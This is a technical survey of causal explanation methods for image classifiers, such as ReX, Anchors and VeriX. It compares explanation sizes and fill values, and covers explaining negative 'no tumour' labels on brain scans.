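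The repetition in step 5 matters because a single random division can cut through the decisive object. If the object lies in the middle of the picture, all four quarters may score the same, which doesn't help locate it. Chockler and colleagues show an example with a person standing in front of a bus. After one division, the map of scores is made of coarse rectangles. After more divisions, two peaks appear on either side of the person, and after 100 the rear tyre dominates.

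The method is practical because the number of classifier runs grows at most linearly with the number of pixels, but the final set may not be minimal. Sun and colleagues note that, in the same greedy procedure, a pixel added early can become unnecessary once later pixels are added. They expect little redundancy because highly ranked pixels should have more effect on the label.

The 2026 version instead defines a pixel's "sufficient responsibility" as 1 divided by the size of the smallest single-context explanation that contains it, or 0 if there is none. For the three regions, the older formula gives A and C a score of 1 and B a score of 0, because hiding either A or C changes the label of the unmasked picture. The newer formula gives A a score of 1 and the others 0. The 2025 text already contains an example that fits the newer formula, in which two regions are both required for the label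 and each scores 0.5. By the 2025 formula, each should score 1, since hiding either one removes the label.

The choice of score can change the result. With the older scores, A and C are tied. If C comes first in the ranking, ReX uncovers C, finds no label, then uncovers A and returns {A, C}. If A comes first, it returns {A}. In both cases ReX has tested the final set only against a masked background. Step 6 does not check whether uncovering B would remove the label. The algorithm in the 2025 version therefore approximates a single-context explanation, although that version defines K as the set of all maskings.

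ReX normally returns one set, while many images have several. MultEx, which Chockler and colleagues describe in the 2023 paper, extracts further explanations from the same kind of ranking. For a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 labels "racket", it finds three minimal sufficient sets. Two overlap the racket and have a confidence of about 0.23. The third is a piece of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. A tool that stopped after the first set could have missed this apparent fault in the classifier. The number of explanations can grow exponentially with image size, so no tool can be expected to list them all.

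### How large the explanations are

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other tools on three networks: ResNet50, ConvNext and ViT (a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches). The table gives the average share of an ImageNet photograph that the sufficient set covers. RISE, one of the other tools, scores a pixel by the classifier's average confidence over random masks that leave the pixel visible.

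| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX has the smallest average size on every network, although its lead over Grad-CAM on ConvNext is only half a percentage point. Sizes vary widely between photographs. For ReX on ResNet50, the standard deviation is 3.5 percentage points, slightly more than the average.

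The other tools do not search for minimal sufficient sets, so Chockler and colleagues compared them by applying ReX's extraction procedure to each tool's ranking. The table therefore shows how soon each ranking restores the label on a masked background, which is the task ReX was built for. A tool whose scores measure something else may do badly here even if they measure it accurately.

The sizes are also specific to one fill value. Chockler and colleagues refer only to a predefined masking colour, but Kelly and Chockler give ReX's default as 0.

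On other measures the results are mixed. An insertion curve records the classifier's confidence as pixels are added in order of rank, and a larger area under the curve counts as better. ReX has the largest area on all four datasets with ResNet50, but LIME has a larger area than ReX on all four with ViT. Chockler and colleagues also measured how much of each sufficient set lies inside a human-drawn outline of the object. With ResNet50, ReX reaches 64% on the VOC2012 dataset, about twice the figure for any other tool. On ECSSD, a dataset of more complex scenes, ReX reaches 62%, behind Grad-CAM at 67% and LIME at 65%. The 2025 version's conclusion that ReX is superior on "all other measures" is therefore too broad, even excluding deletion curves, which its authors reject as a measure of quality.

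ReX took about 4 seconds to rank the pixels and 6 seconds including extraction. Grad-CAM ranked them almost instantly and took about 4 seconds including extraction. The 2025 abstract called ReX the most efficient tool. In the 2026 abstract, Chockler and colleagues call it the most efficient black-box tool, a category that excludes Grad-CAM because Grad-CAM needs access to the network's hidden layers.

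### Necessary and complete explanations

The single-context explanation of the three-region picture omits region C, even though hiding C removes the label. Kelly and Chockler define a second kind of explanation, the necessary explanation, which does include such regions. It is a minimal set of pixels that changes the label when hidden while the rest of the picture stays visible. The three-region picture has two necessary explanations, {A} and {C}.

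Kelly and Chockler prove that when K consists of all maskings, every sufficient set shares at least one pixel with every necessary explanation. If the two had no pixel in common, one could hide the necessary set and leave the sufficient set visible. The picture would then have to keep its label because the sufficient set is visible and lose it because the necessary set is hidden, which is impossible. Accordingly, {A, C} overlaps both {A} and {C}. The single-context explanation {A}, however, does not overlap {C}, and Kelly and Chockler note that the same can happen with the ladybug photograph.

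In logic-based research on explanations, a "contrastive explanation" is a minimal set of features that can change the output while all other features keep their actual values. If pixels can only be visible or hidden, this is the same as a necessary explanation, and Kelly and Chockler use the two names together in one figure caption. But one of their lemmas equates contrastive explanations with single-context sufficient ones. For the three regions, the lemma holds if the starting point is the fully masked picture, where uncovering A is the only minimal change that alters the output, but not if it is the unmasked picture, where the contrastive explanations are {A} and {C}.

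A complete explanation is a minimal set of pixels that is both sufficient and necessary. Showing only these pixels on a masked background restores the label, and hiding them in the original image removes it. For the three regions, {A} is complete by this definition. The name can mislead, since {A} leaves out C, and hiding C also removes the label. If the set must be sufficient over all maskings, the complete explanation becomes {A, C}.

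Kelly and Chockler's algorithm for complete explanations goes through ReX's ranking and tests two images at each step, one showing only the pixels selected so far and the other showing everything else. The search stops when the first image has the original label, with enough confidence, and the second does not. Kelly and Chockler present the result as an approximation over all partial maskings, but testing two images per step cannot establish that. If A comes first in the ranking, the algorithm stops at {A} and never tests A with B.

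The confidence requirement addresses another weakness of small sufficient sets, which often get the right label with very low confidence. ResNet50 labels one photograph "washbasin" with confidence 0.6, but gives the sufficient set a confidence of only 0.04 for that label. Kelly and Chockler therefore let the user require at least a fraction δ of the original confidence. With this requirement, the complete explanation of the washbasin has a confidence of 0.757, higher than the whole photograph's.

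The second image shows how the classifier labels the picture without the explanation. When its complete explanation is hidden, the washbasin is labeled "toilet seat" and the ladybug "leaf beetle". A colobus monkey is labeled as a guenon, another kind of monkey, which suggests that the classifier used the hidden pixels around the muzzle to distinguish the species. The new label is usually close to the old one in the ImageNet hierarchy, but there are exceptions. For example, the label of a picture that the network MobileNet wrongly classifies as "ox" changes to "moped".

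A 1-complete explanation must also reproduce the original confidence, by default to four decimal places. To match it, the algorithm adds what Kelly and Chockler call adjustment pixels. If the network's confidence in the complete explanation is too low, the algorithm adds highly ranked pixels, and if it is too high, it adds those with the lowest scores. For the washbasin, the 1-complete explanation covers 82% of the photograph. Its adjustment pixels lower the confidence from about 0.75 to 0.6, although the network labels them "washbasin" when they appear alone.

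Kelly and Chockler ran the procedure on three datasets with ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin-T, a second transformer network. With ReX's ranking, 1-complete explanations covered about 53% of the image on average, compared with 54% for LIME and 59% for Grad-CAM. The sufficient sets from the same rankings differed far more in size. Kelly and Chockler take the similar figures as a sign that all three rankings perform well. The figures may also be similar because the target is demanding, and any ranking may have to uncover about half the image before the confidence agrees to four decimal places.

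## Explaining "no tumour" by limiting the regions considered

ReX searches for visible pixels that restore a label, which suits "tumour" much better than "no tumour". A classifier of brain scans with these two classes will probably label a fully masked scan "no tumour", because a blank image contains nothing that looks like a tumour. The single-context explanation of every healthy scan is then the empty set. There is usually no necessary explanation, because hiding healthy tissue doesn't create a tumour unless the fill looks like one.

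Chockler and Halpern let pixels range over colours instead of only "visible" and "hidden", and they claim that Halpern's definition then covers absence without being modified. Pixels from a healthy scan explain "no tumour" if painting them into other scans produces that label with high probability, and if some minimal change involving at least one of them produces the label "tumour". Many sets of pixels meet these conditions, but most are useless as explanations.

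### Why almost any pixel predicts "no tumour"

Most tools rank the pixels of an image and build an explanation from the top of the ranking. The tumour's pixels should come first in a scan that has one, but there is no such order in a healthy scan. A brain tumour can appear in any part of the brain, so Chockler and Halpern consider all pixels equally important for the label "no tumour". They concluded in 2024 that no existing tool could explain an absence.

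The rarity of tumours adds a second difficulty. Fewer than 1% of people develop a brain tumour in their lifetime, and far fewer have one at any given moment. Suppose that one scan in a thousand shows a tumour. If we copy a single pixel from a healthy scan into a random scan, the label is "no tumour" about 99.9% of the time, so the pixel's grade for sufficiency, β, is about 0.999. Its grade for causes, α, can also be high. In some other scan, the same pixel has a different value and belongs to an explanation of "tumour". Copying that whole explanation into the healthy scan typically changes the label to "tumour", which makes the pixel's healthy value part of a cause of "no tumour". An arbitrary pixel can therefore have a goodness close to (1, 1), although no doctor would accept it as a reason.

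Chockler and Halpern keep the definition but take the probabilities from scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, so that tumours are much more common. They also require α and β to be very close to 1. An explanation then has to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites, with values that make a tumour at those sites very improbable.

Chockler and Halpern model this kind of explanation on a radiologist who justifies a negative finding to a colleague by pointing to the most suspicious places and saying why the features there do not indicate a tumour. The remark that certain pixels can't belong to a tumour corresponds to sufficiency, and the remark that certain pixels would have to look different corresponds to the causal condition. Since the radiologist discusses only a few places, Chockler and Halpern suggest limiting the explanation to such places by either lowering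 β or restricting K to contexts in which every unsuspicious region is white or has "some other neutral color".

### Four regions with unequal risk

The comparison below uses an example invented for this report. The brain is divided into four regions. Among patients with a suspected tumour, the probability of a tumour is 0.06 in the first region, 0.03 in the second, 0.008 in the third and 0.002 in the fourth. No patient has more than one tumour, so 90% have none. The classifier makes no mistakes, and the scan to be explained is healthy in all four regions.

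If we copy some healthy regions from the scan being explained into a random patient's scan, the classifier outputs "no tumour" unless that patient has a tumour in one of the other regions. The highest β a set of regions can reach is therefore 1 minus the sum of the tumour probabilities of the regions outside it.

| Healthy regions painted in | Highest β over all contexts | Highest β with the third and fourth regions always filled |
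|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| First | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| First and second | 0.99 | 1 |
| All four | 1 | 1 |

Over all contexts, β = 1 requires all four regions, β = 0.985 requires the first two, and β = 0.95 requires only the first. If β is 0.90 or less, the smallest sufficient set is empty.

The empty set contains no pixel that could be part of a cause, so requiring α to be above zero excludes it. But at β = 0.90, each region alone then qualifies as an explanation, including the fourth, where hardly anybody has a tumour. The explanation is therefore still an arbitrary choice, now of a region rather than a pixel.

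The useful values of β therefore lie between 0.90 and 1. This reconciles Chockler and Halpern's advice to keep β very close to 1 for rare events with their advice to make it "sufficiently small" to focus on suspicious regions. The useful range also depends on the patients. If every tumour probability were a hundred times smaller, as it might be in the general population, the empty set would already reach 0.999. Only a β above 0.9997 and no higher than 0.9999 would single out the first two regions.

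Lowering β also focuses the explanation only when the risk is uneven. Suppose the same total risk of 0.10 were spread equally over a hundred small regions. A β of 0.985 would then require 85 of them, and any 85 would do. Chockler and Halpern suggest choosing the smallest candidate set, but here all the candidates are the same size.

The last column of the table shows the other method, which fills the third and fourth regions in every scan. If the classifier treats the fill as healthy tissue, patients with a tumour in those regions count as tumour-free. Three kinds of context remain: a tumour in the first region (probability 0.06), a tumour in the second (0.03) and no tumour (0.91). The first two regions are sufficient in all of them, so they form the explanation even at β = 1.

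Both methods can thus return the same two regions, but the results mean different things. Over all contexts, the result means that healthy tissue in the first two regions makes the label "no tumour" 99% likely, and the remaining 1% is the probability of a tumour in one of the other two. With the fill, it means that the first two regions determine the label when the other two are blank, and we can't infer from this what the blank regions originally contained. Among 1,000 suspected patients, ten have a tumour in the third or fourth region, and the restricted K replaces all ten of their scans with tumour-free ones.

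The restricted explanation's higher β (1, compared with 0.99) is therefore not a reason to prefer it. It is useful to a doctor who asks why the classifier found nothing in two particular places, but explaining why the whole scan was labelled "no tumour" requires the version that still counts the other places.

### What the restriction takes for granted

The restricted explanation depends on the choice of suspicious regions, and its β can be high even if that choice is bad. For example, if every region except the fourth were filled, the fourth region alone would explain "no tumour" with β = 1. Over all contexts, the same region reaches only 0.902. The choice therefore needs support from outside the calculation, such as a radiologist's judgement or records of where tumours occur. Lowering β requires the same knowledge, expressed as probabilities, but the risk in the omitted regions remains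 visible in the result.

The restriction also needs a fill that the classifier does not classify as disease. If it classifies the filled regions as tumours, every context in K has the label "tumour", and no explanation of "no tumour" can exist, because Halpern's definition requires the label to hold in at least one context. Conversely, a classifier that was not trained on half-blank scans might output "no tumour" whatever the visible regions show, and then the empty set would be sufficient throughout K.

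White is a risky fill value for some brain scans. Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023), in *MRxaI*, studied a classifier of magnetic resonance images (MRI) that had to rely on the brighter signal of pixels containing tumour. A white region would be as bright as the image allows. Their classifier also tended to treat eyeballs as signs of cancer, perhaps because they have sharp boundaries, like tumours. A flat patch of any colour can also create sharp boundaries if it differs enough from the surrounding tissue.

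A user can test a fill before relying on it by filling the unsuspicious regions of some scans and checking that the labels don't change. Healthy scans should stay labelled "no tumour", and scans with a tumour outside the filled regions should stay labelled "tumour". The test takes one run of the classifier per scan, but passing it on a sample doesn't guarantee the same result on every scan.

K could also consist of ordinary, unfilled scans, excluding those with a tumour in the third or fourth region. The first two regions would again be sufficient, and K would include the original scan, which it does not when every context has blank regions. But constructing this K would require knowing which scans have a tumour in the third or fourth region. Filling regions does not require this information, so it may be easier in practice.

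### A net of pixels, and a cat at sea

Knowledge about tumours can also shorten an explanation without excluding any region. Chockler and Halpern suggest that if doctors know the size of the smallest possible tumour, the explanation can be a "net" of pixels that cannot be part of a tumour, spaced closer together than that size. Any tumour would cover at least one of these pixels, so healthy values at all of them rule out a tumour anywhere in the image. Chockler and Halpern concede that such an explanation may be less natural than a radiologist's.

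The spacing has to account for the tumour's shape. Suppose the smallest tumour is a disc 16 pixels across. A square net with a pixel every 15 rows and columns satisfies the description, but a tumour could still fit between the pixels, because the centre of each square is more than 10 pixels from its corners and the disc has a radius of 8. A spacing of 11 leaves no room for the tumour. On a 256 by 256 scan, that takes at most 576 pixels, less than 1% of the image.

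The net is a good argument that the patient has no tumour, if a single pixel's value can rule out a tumour at that spot. It is less certain that the net explains the classifier's label. Sufficiency requires painting the net into other scans, including scans with tumours. Those scans would then show a tumour with isolated healthy pixels in it, which a classifier could easily still call "tumour". Leaving all scans with tumours out of K would not help, because the empty set would then be sufficient. The net explains the label only if the classifier itself uses the minimum size.

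Chockler and Halpern's other example is a seascape in which a classifier finds no cat. Since cats are not marine animals, the explanation can leave out the sea and cover only the parts where a cat might be. They think this is feasible in practice. As with the suspicious regions of a brain, the shortcut relies on facts about the world that the classifier may not have learned. An explanation that leaves out the sea would miss a cat on a boat and would not show why the classifier didn't mistake a wave for a cat.

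### Brain scans and the choice of regions

Limiting an explanation to suspicious regions requires anatomically meaningful regions of the brain. MRxaI (preprint 2023, workshop proceedings 2025) shows how an automatic division can fall short. Blake and colleagues ran five explanation tools on a classifier based on ResNet50. Their data consisted of 3,929 image slices from 110 patients with low-grade glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 1,370 of the slices showed a tumour. They excluded the healthy slices, nearly two thirds of the total, because they saw no clear definition of an explanation for a negative label, and they excluded another 118 slices in which the classifier had missed the tumour.

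For the remaining slices, Blake and colleagues compared each tool's explanation with a radiologist's outline of the tumour. One measure was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. It is 0 when the sets do not overlap and 1 when they are identical. Because it ignores how far a wrong explanation lies from the tumour, they devised a penalised Dice coefficient as their main measure. This is the average of three scores: the ordinary coefficient, how close the two centres are, and how similar the two areas are in size. They also counted the separate areas in each explanation, since a doctor has to check every one.

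| Tool | Mean penalised Dice coefficient | Mean Dice coefficient | Mean number of separate areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.55 | 0.42 | 1.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.41 | 0.33 | 9.08 |
| SHAP | 0.33 | 0.27 | 11.96 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.10 | 2.64 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.16 | 2.41 |

LIME divides a picture into segments with an algorithm that follows visible contours. On these scans it produced about 40 segments per slice, which were generally too large for the relevant features and did not match anatomical structures. A small tumour could therefore share a segment with much healthy tissue. The segments occasionally traced part of an irregular tumour, which the other tools could not. Blake and colleagues suggest that segmentation software made for brain images could give more meaningful regions, and the same software might also define the suspicious regions of a restricted K.

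LIME's fill value was also a handicap. By default, LIME replaces a hidden segment with the segment's mean value, and brain scans are so uniform that the masked copies varied little. Blake and colleagues say that neither zeros nor mean values are clinically meaningful replacements, and propose generating healthy-looking tissue instead.

RISE failed because of the masks it happened to draw. Each mask hid only about 10% of the image, and 77% of the masked copies kept the label "tumour", which left too few label changes to learn from. The masks also almost never covered the front of the head. Blake and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, so every scan received the same masks, and the heat maps often favoured the front of the head. The sampled masks act as a context set that nobody chose, and here they happened to leave out a region.

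The ranking of the tools should be treated with some caution because the study used one classifier, one dataset and mostly default settings, and its authors include developers of ReX. The Dice coefficients also varied widely between scans, with standard deviations of about 0.2 for both ReX and Grad-CAM. The 2023 preprint says that ReX outperformed Grad-CAM, while *Explainable AI for the Classification of Brain MRIs* (Blake, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes the two as on par, which seems the safer reading.

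### Direct attempts to explain a negative label

*Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* (Kelly, Chockler and Blake, 2025) supplies the definition missing from MRxaI, along with an algorithm and a tool called nito. The algorithm treats the classifier as a black box. It computes an explanation template in advance from the classifier and a dataset, then projects that template onto each new scan. According to the ReX documentation, the algorithm uses ReX explanations.

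A healthy scan provides no ranking of its own pixels, but other scans in a dataset can show where the classifier finds tumours. The result then depends on the scans in the dataset, much as a restricted K depends on who selects the suspicious regions. Kelly and colleagues tried nito on several medical datasets of solid tumours and treat absence in general images, such as the missing cat, as a possible extension.

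Another approach builds the explanation into the classifier. *Explainable Image Recognition via Enhanced Slot-attention Based Classifier* (2024) presents E-SCOUTER, which can give negative explanations by identifying parts of an image that count against a class. This helps to distinguish similar categories, since a feature of one can be evidence against the other. It is less clear what part of a healthy brain image would count as evidence against a tumour, since the reason for the label is that nothing unusual is there. E-SCOUTER is also itself a classifier, so it cannot explain the decisions of another classifier that a hospital already uses.

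### Changing a healthy scan until the label changes

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* addresses the radiologist's other remark, about what would have to look different. The paper calls explanations based on masking "less insightful" for negative labels, because masking is used to locate a tumour and a negative scan has none. Its method instead creates a counterfactual image by editing a scan labeled "no tumour" until the classifier labels it "tumour", while trying to keep the edit small.

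The method draws on explanations that ReX has already computed for scans with the label "tumour", typically with a fill value of 0. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. The algorithm finds the stored "tumour" scan that is closest to the negative scan, pixel by pixel.
2. It takes the pixel values in that scan's explanation, removes duplicates and sorts them.
3. It places a small rectangle on the negative scan, at the location of the stored explanation. A clinician can choose a different location.
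4. It moves each pixel inside the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list and runs the classifier again.
5. If the label stays the same, it takes larger steps until the scan has changed by a set maximum, and then tries a larger rectangle.
6. Once the label changes, it can smooth the outline of the edit. If no rectangle works, it returns nothing.

The fill value therefore affects which pixels belong to the stored explanations, but it does not appear in the finished image. Everything outside the edited area keeps its original content, so the unsuspicious parts of the brain do not have to be filled with a neutral colour. The published procedure does not run the classifier again after smoothing, which is a weakness because the classifier could in principle label the smoothed image "no tumour" again.

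The tests used the brain dataset from MRxaI and a set of skin images, with a separate classifier for each. They covered every test image that the classifier labelled negative (560 brain slices and 277 skin images), including those in which it had missed a real tumour. This matches clinical use, where the person who wants an explanation does not yet know whether the label is right.

A counterfactual counted as successful if it changed the label and stayed within a given distance of the original. Two of the distance measures were LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to people, and one based on structural similarity (SSIM). ReX's complete explanations, which are both sufficient and necessary, gave the best results at short distances. They succeeded in 85% of cases on the brain scans, at limits of 0.25 for LPIPS and 0.2 for SSIM, and in 67% of cases on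 the skin images, at limits of 0.48 for LPIPS and 0.21 for SSIM.

The comparison included two generative methods, which train a second network to produce images of the other class, and a naive method that pastes the stored explanation into the image. On the skin images, both generative methods and the naive method with complete explanations succeeded more often when the limits were loose, but only by altering much of the picture. The naive method sometimes replaced the entire lesion. One of the generative methods, a generative adversarial network, turned different brain scans into very similar pictures, which suggests it had learned a shortcut.

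A counterfactual does not identify the regions that led the classifier to label a scan "no tumour". In the four-region example, painting a tumour into any region would change the label, so an edit to the first region does not show that that region mattered more than the fourth. The paper's purpose is instead to audit the classifier. If a small edit that no doctor would mistake for a tumour changes the label, the classifier has a fault.

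The edits can only be as varied as the stored scans that supply their values, so a kind of tumour that is rare in the collection may never be used in an edit. The paper leaves it to future work to determine whether clinicians find the images useful.

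## Explanations that must hold whatever the other pixels are

ReX tests its final set of pixels against a single background, so the set may not keep the label on other backgrounds. Some tools accept a set only if it keeps the label on many backgrounds, or on every possible one. These tools use a larger context set K, and by the nesting rule, any set that passes the stricter test contains one that passes the weaker test. The increase in explanation size depends on which backgrounds K includes and whether a few failures are acceptable.

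### Anchors: sufficient in 95% of cases

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, write explanations as rules. A rule A lists some features of the input x, and it is an anchor if changes to the other features almost never affect the output. In the sentence "This movie is not bad", the words "not" and "bad" together are an anchor for the label "positive". In an image, the rule lists regions that keep their original content. The requirement is

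prec(A) = Pr[f(z) = f(x)] ≥ τ

where f is the classifier and z is a random altered input that still satisfies A. Ribeiro and colleagues call this probability the precision and set τ to 0.95, so the label may change in one altered image out of twenty. Precision corresponds to the sufficiency grade β, with the altered images as K.

To alter a photograph, the tool keeps the regions in A and covers the rest with another image, so the fill is a varying picture instead of one flat colour. In the paper's example, the network Inception-V3 labels a photograph "beagle", and the anchor consists of several parts of the dog. The network still returns "beagle" with more than 90% confidence when those parts appear underwater, in the sky or on a human body, which a black fill could not have shown. Ribeiro and colleagues infer that features people would consider essential to a beagle, such as legs, are less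 essential to the network.

There are too many altered images to compute the precision exactly, so the tool estimates it from samples:

1. It starts with the empty rule, which every image satisfies.
2. It extends each current rule by one more region, in every possible way.
3. It samples altered images for these candidates, concentrating on the ones that are hardest to tell apart, and keeps the ten that seem most precise.
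4. For a promising candidate, it continues sampling until it is confident that the precision is above or below τ.
5. Among the rules that pass, it returns the one with the highest coverage, meaning the one that a random altered input is most likely to satisfy.

As a rough guide to the number of samples, if a set of regions chosen in advance keeps the label in all 59 random composites tested, we can be 95% confident that its precision is at least 0.95. A less precise set would pass all 59 tests less than 5% of the time. No number of samples could establish in this way that the label never changes.

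Ribeiro and colleagues describe their composite images as unrealistic and "admittedly bizarre". They say that such alterations give some insight but do not allow comparisons between the explanations of different images. One reason may be that each explanation depends on which pictures are superimposed. A beagle's anchor would probably need to include more regions if those pictures showed other dogs than if they showed clouds.

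### The objection from the authors of ReX

Chockler and colleagues object that explanations of this kind are less intuitive for images, but their only support is a reference to the results of Anchors. They did not measure how intuitive those results are, and they did not include Anchors among the eight tools they compared with ReX. Anchors also does not quite impose the requirement they criticise, because it allows failures and tests only composites with other pictures.

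There is some evidence that people can use anchors, but it does not cover anchors made of image regions. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a model's output on new cases, or to answer "I don't know". In two of the four tests, the model answered questions about a picture. For the first picture, the students' predictions were right 93% of the time after they had seen one anchor, 57.5% after one LIME explanation and 61.5% with no explanation. For the second, the figures were 98.9%, 76.3% and 68.4%. The anchors in both tests consisted of words from the question, and the other two tests used tables of data.

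The difference in size is better documented. Bassan, Eliav and Gur report in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* that Anchors' explanations covered an average of 20% of an ImageNet picture with a ResNet50 network. ReX's averaged 3.3% with the same type of network, in a separate study that used different pictures and procedures. But a larger explanation can be more intuitive, because a fifth of a photograph may show a recognisable head, while 3% may show only a patch of fur.

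The objection also conflicts with the principle, which Chockler and colleagues endorse in their introduction, that a good explanation should reveal what information the classifier uses, even if people do not find it intuitive. By that standard, they would have to show that Anchors misidentifies the pixels the label depends on.

### One check per pixel

Abductive explanations allow no failures and require no sampling. Let v be the pixel values of the original image and c its label. A set of pixels X is an abductive explanation if

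for every image x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then the label of x is c

and no smaller set inside X has this property. Other authors use the names "prime implicant explanation" and "sufficient reason". Kelly and Chockler prove that abductive explanations are the same as sufficient explanations for a K that contains all contexts.

Running the classifier on every such image is impossible. If 100 pixels are free and each has 256 possible brightness levels, there are about 10²⁴⁰ images. A verifier instead analyzes the network as a mathematical function, and either proves that no permitted image changes the label or finds one that does. It needs the network's weights, whereas Anchors and ReX need only its outputs.

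Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, use a verifier in a deletion algorithm, which tries to free one pixel after another:

1. Record the label c of the original image. Start with two empty lists, A for the pixels in the explanation and B for the pixels that are free to vary. Choose an order for the pixels.
2. Take the next pixel i. Let it vary together with all the pixels in B, and hold every other pixel at its original value.
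3. Have the verifier check whether the label is c for every permitted combination of values.
4. If the answer is yes, add i to B. If it is no, add i to A and save the image that changed the label.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every pixel is in one of the lists. Return A and the saved images.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with nine pixels. The verifier first confirms that pixel 1 can vary without changing the label, then pixels 1 and 2 together, then pixels 1, 2 and 3. When it adds pixel 4, it finds an image with a different label, so pixel 4 goes into the explanation. The same happens with pixels 5 and 8 but not with 6, 7 and 9, so the explanation consists of pixels 4, 5 and 8.

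One pass is enough because a failed check is final. If the label can change when pixels 1 to 4 vary, it can also change when more pixels vary, because the additional pixels can keep their original values. In single-context explanations, a failed check is not necessarily final.

The resulting set is minimal, but another order may produce a smaller one. Each pixel in the resulting set comes with a saved counterfactual image that shows how changing that pixel, along with free pixels, gives the picture another label.

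The guarantee requires a verifier that never wrongly answers yes. If the verifier sometimes fails to reach an answer, the algorithm can treat the check as failed and keep the pixel. The explanation is then still sufficient but may contain unnecessary pixels.

Kelly and Chockler consider abductive explanations unsuitable for image classifiers because they can be computed effectively only for monotonic or linear models. VeriX doesn't require either property, but it limits how far the free pixels may vary.

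### Limiting how far each pixel may change

Without a limit, the free pixels can together show anything. Once they cover enough of the picture, they could form another object, or a pattern that the network mistakes for one, and the label may change. The verifier then has to reject freeing any more pixels, so most of the picture ends up in the explanation. For the four-pixel toy picture, the explanation over the full context set was all four pixels, which is correct but doesn't show which part matters.

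Wu and colleagues therefore let each free pixel vary only within a distance ε of its original value. For a classifier, a set A is a robust explanation if every image x′ that has the original values in A and satisfies

‖x_B − x′_B‖ₚ ≤ ε

gets the original label, where B contains all the pixels outside A. The subscript p selects a way of measuring distance. With p = ∞, the condition means that no free pixel may change by more than ε. Work on text classifiers had already introduced such "distance-restricted" explanations, but Wu and colleagues apply the idea to images, where pixel values vary continuously.

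In the toy picture, the pixels are (9, 2, 8, 2) and the left column exceeds the right by 13. The label "left" requires a difference of at least 7, so the difference can fall by 6 without changing the label. Each free pixel can lower the difference by up to ε, so k free pixels cannot change the label as long as kε is at most 6.

| ε | Pixels that can be free together | Pixels in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
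| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 to 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 or more | 0 | 4 |

At ε = 1, no permitted change affects the label, so the explanation is empty. Wu and colleagues note that a meaningful explanation then requires a larger ε. From ε = 7 upwards, the explanation is the whole picture, as it is for the full context set. A user can therefore get an explanation of any size from this picture by adjusting ε.

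The order in which the algorithm visits the pixels also matters. At ε = 2, it frees the first three pixels and returns the last one. This is the dark bottom-right pixel if the algorithm goes row by row, and the bright top-left pixel if it goes in reverse. All four pixels influence the toy classifier equally, but pixels usually differ in influence. If a classifier with two labels compares a weighted sum of the pixels with a threshold, freeing the pixels with the smallest weights first gives the smallest explanation. Neural networks are not so simple, but Wu and colleagues use a similar heuristic, ordering the pixels by how sensitive the output is to each.

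Wu and colleagues give the example of a handwritten "2" from MNIST, a collection of white digits on black backgrounds. The explanation contains white pixels from the digit and some black pixels around it. They suggest that the pixels at the bottom distinguish the digit from a "7", and that black pixels on the left and in the middle rule out a "0" or a "3". With a black fill, black background pixels can never matter, because hiding them leaves them unchanged. Letting pixels get either lighter or darker can reveal that a label depends on something being absent.

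### Three kinds of sufficiency on the same digits

Bassan, Eliav and Gur distinguish three kinds of sufficiency according to the values that the other pixels may take:

- Baseline sufficiency means that the label stays the same when the other pixels have the values of one fixed background. ReX tests for this.
- Probabilistic sufficiency means that the label stays the same with probability at least 1 − δ when the other pixels take random values from a given distribution. Anchors looks for sets of this kind.
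- Robust sufficiency means that the label stays the same for all values within a certain domain, such as all those within ε of the original. VeriX proves this.

They applied three existing tools to an ordinary network for MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels. The tools were Anchors, SIS (which searches for small sufficient subsets of the input) and a gradient-based search. They tested each tool's explanations in all three ways, using a black baseline, random values from a uniform distribution, and changes of up to 0.12 in the robust test. The last three columns give the share of test digits that kept their label.

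| Tool | Mean size | Black fill | Random values | Changes up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0% | 16.1% | 91.1% | 97.5% |
| SIS | 2.4% | 46.1% | 90.7% | 98.1% |
| Gradient search | 40.4% | 16.7% | 94.1% | 97.6% |

Each row uses the same explanations and the same network, so differences within a row come only from the contexts. Anchors explanations nearly always hold under small changes but usually fail on a single black background. This is consistent with the nesting rule, because the black background is not one of the small changes. Neither context set contains the other, so passing one test implies nothing about the other.

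It is harder to say why black does so much more damage than random values. Bassan and colleagues warn that masked images can mislead a network because they are out-of-distribution. That alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since a field of random grey dots looks even less like a handwritten digit than a partly erased digit does.

The results in the last column are also less impressive than they look. They are almost identical for explanations that cover 2% and 40% of the image, which suggests that most of these digits might keep their labels under small changes even if no pixels were fixed. Testing the empty set would check this.

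The robust test is not a proof either, because Bassan and colleagues use an attack instead of a verifier. The attack is a search that repeatedly adjusts the free pixels in the direction most likely to change the label. It takes ten steps of 0.01 from a random starting point, so no pixel moves more than 0.10, while the permitted range is up to 0.24 wide. The attack can miss an image that changes the label, so the true share of robust explanations can be lower than the table indicates, but not higher.

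### Training a network to explain itself

Bassan and colleagues also propose a way to avoid the search for an explanation. Their method, sufficient subset training (SST), gives a network a second output with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The pixels that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the network processes each image twice, first in full and then with new values in all the pixels outside the explanation. The training minimises

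L = L_pred + λL_faith + ξL_card

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second penalises a change of label between the two passes, and the third penalises large explanations. A higher ξ produces smaller explanations, but they preserve the label less often.

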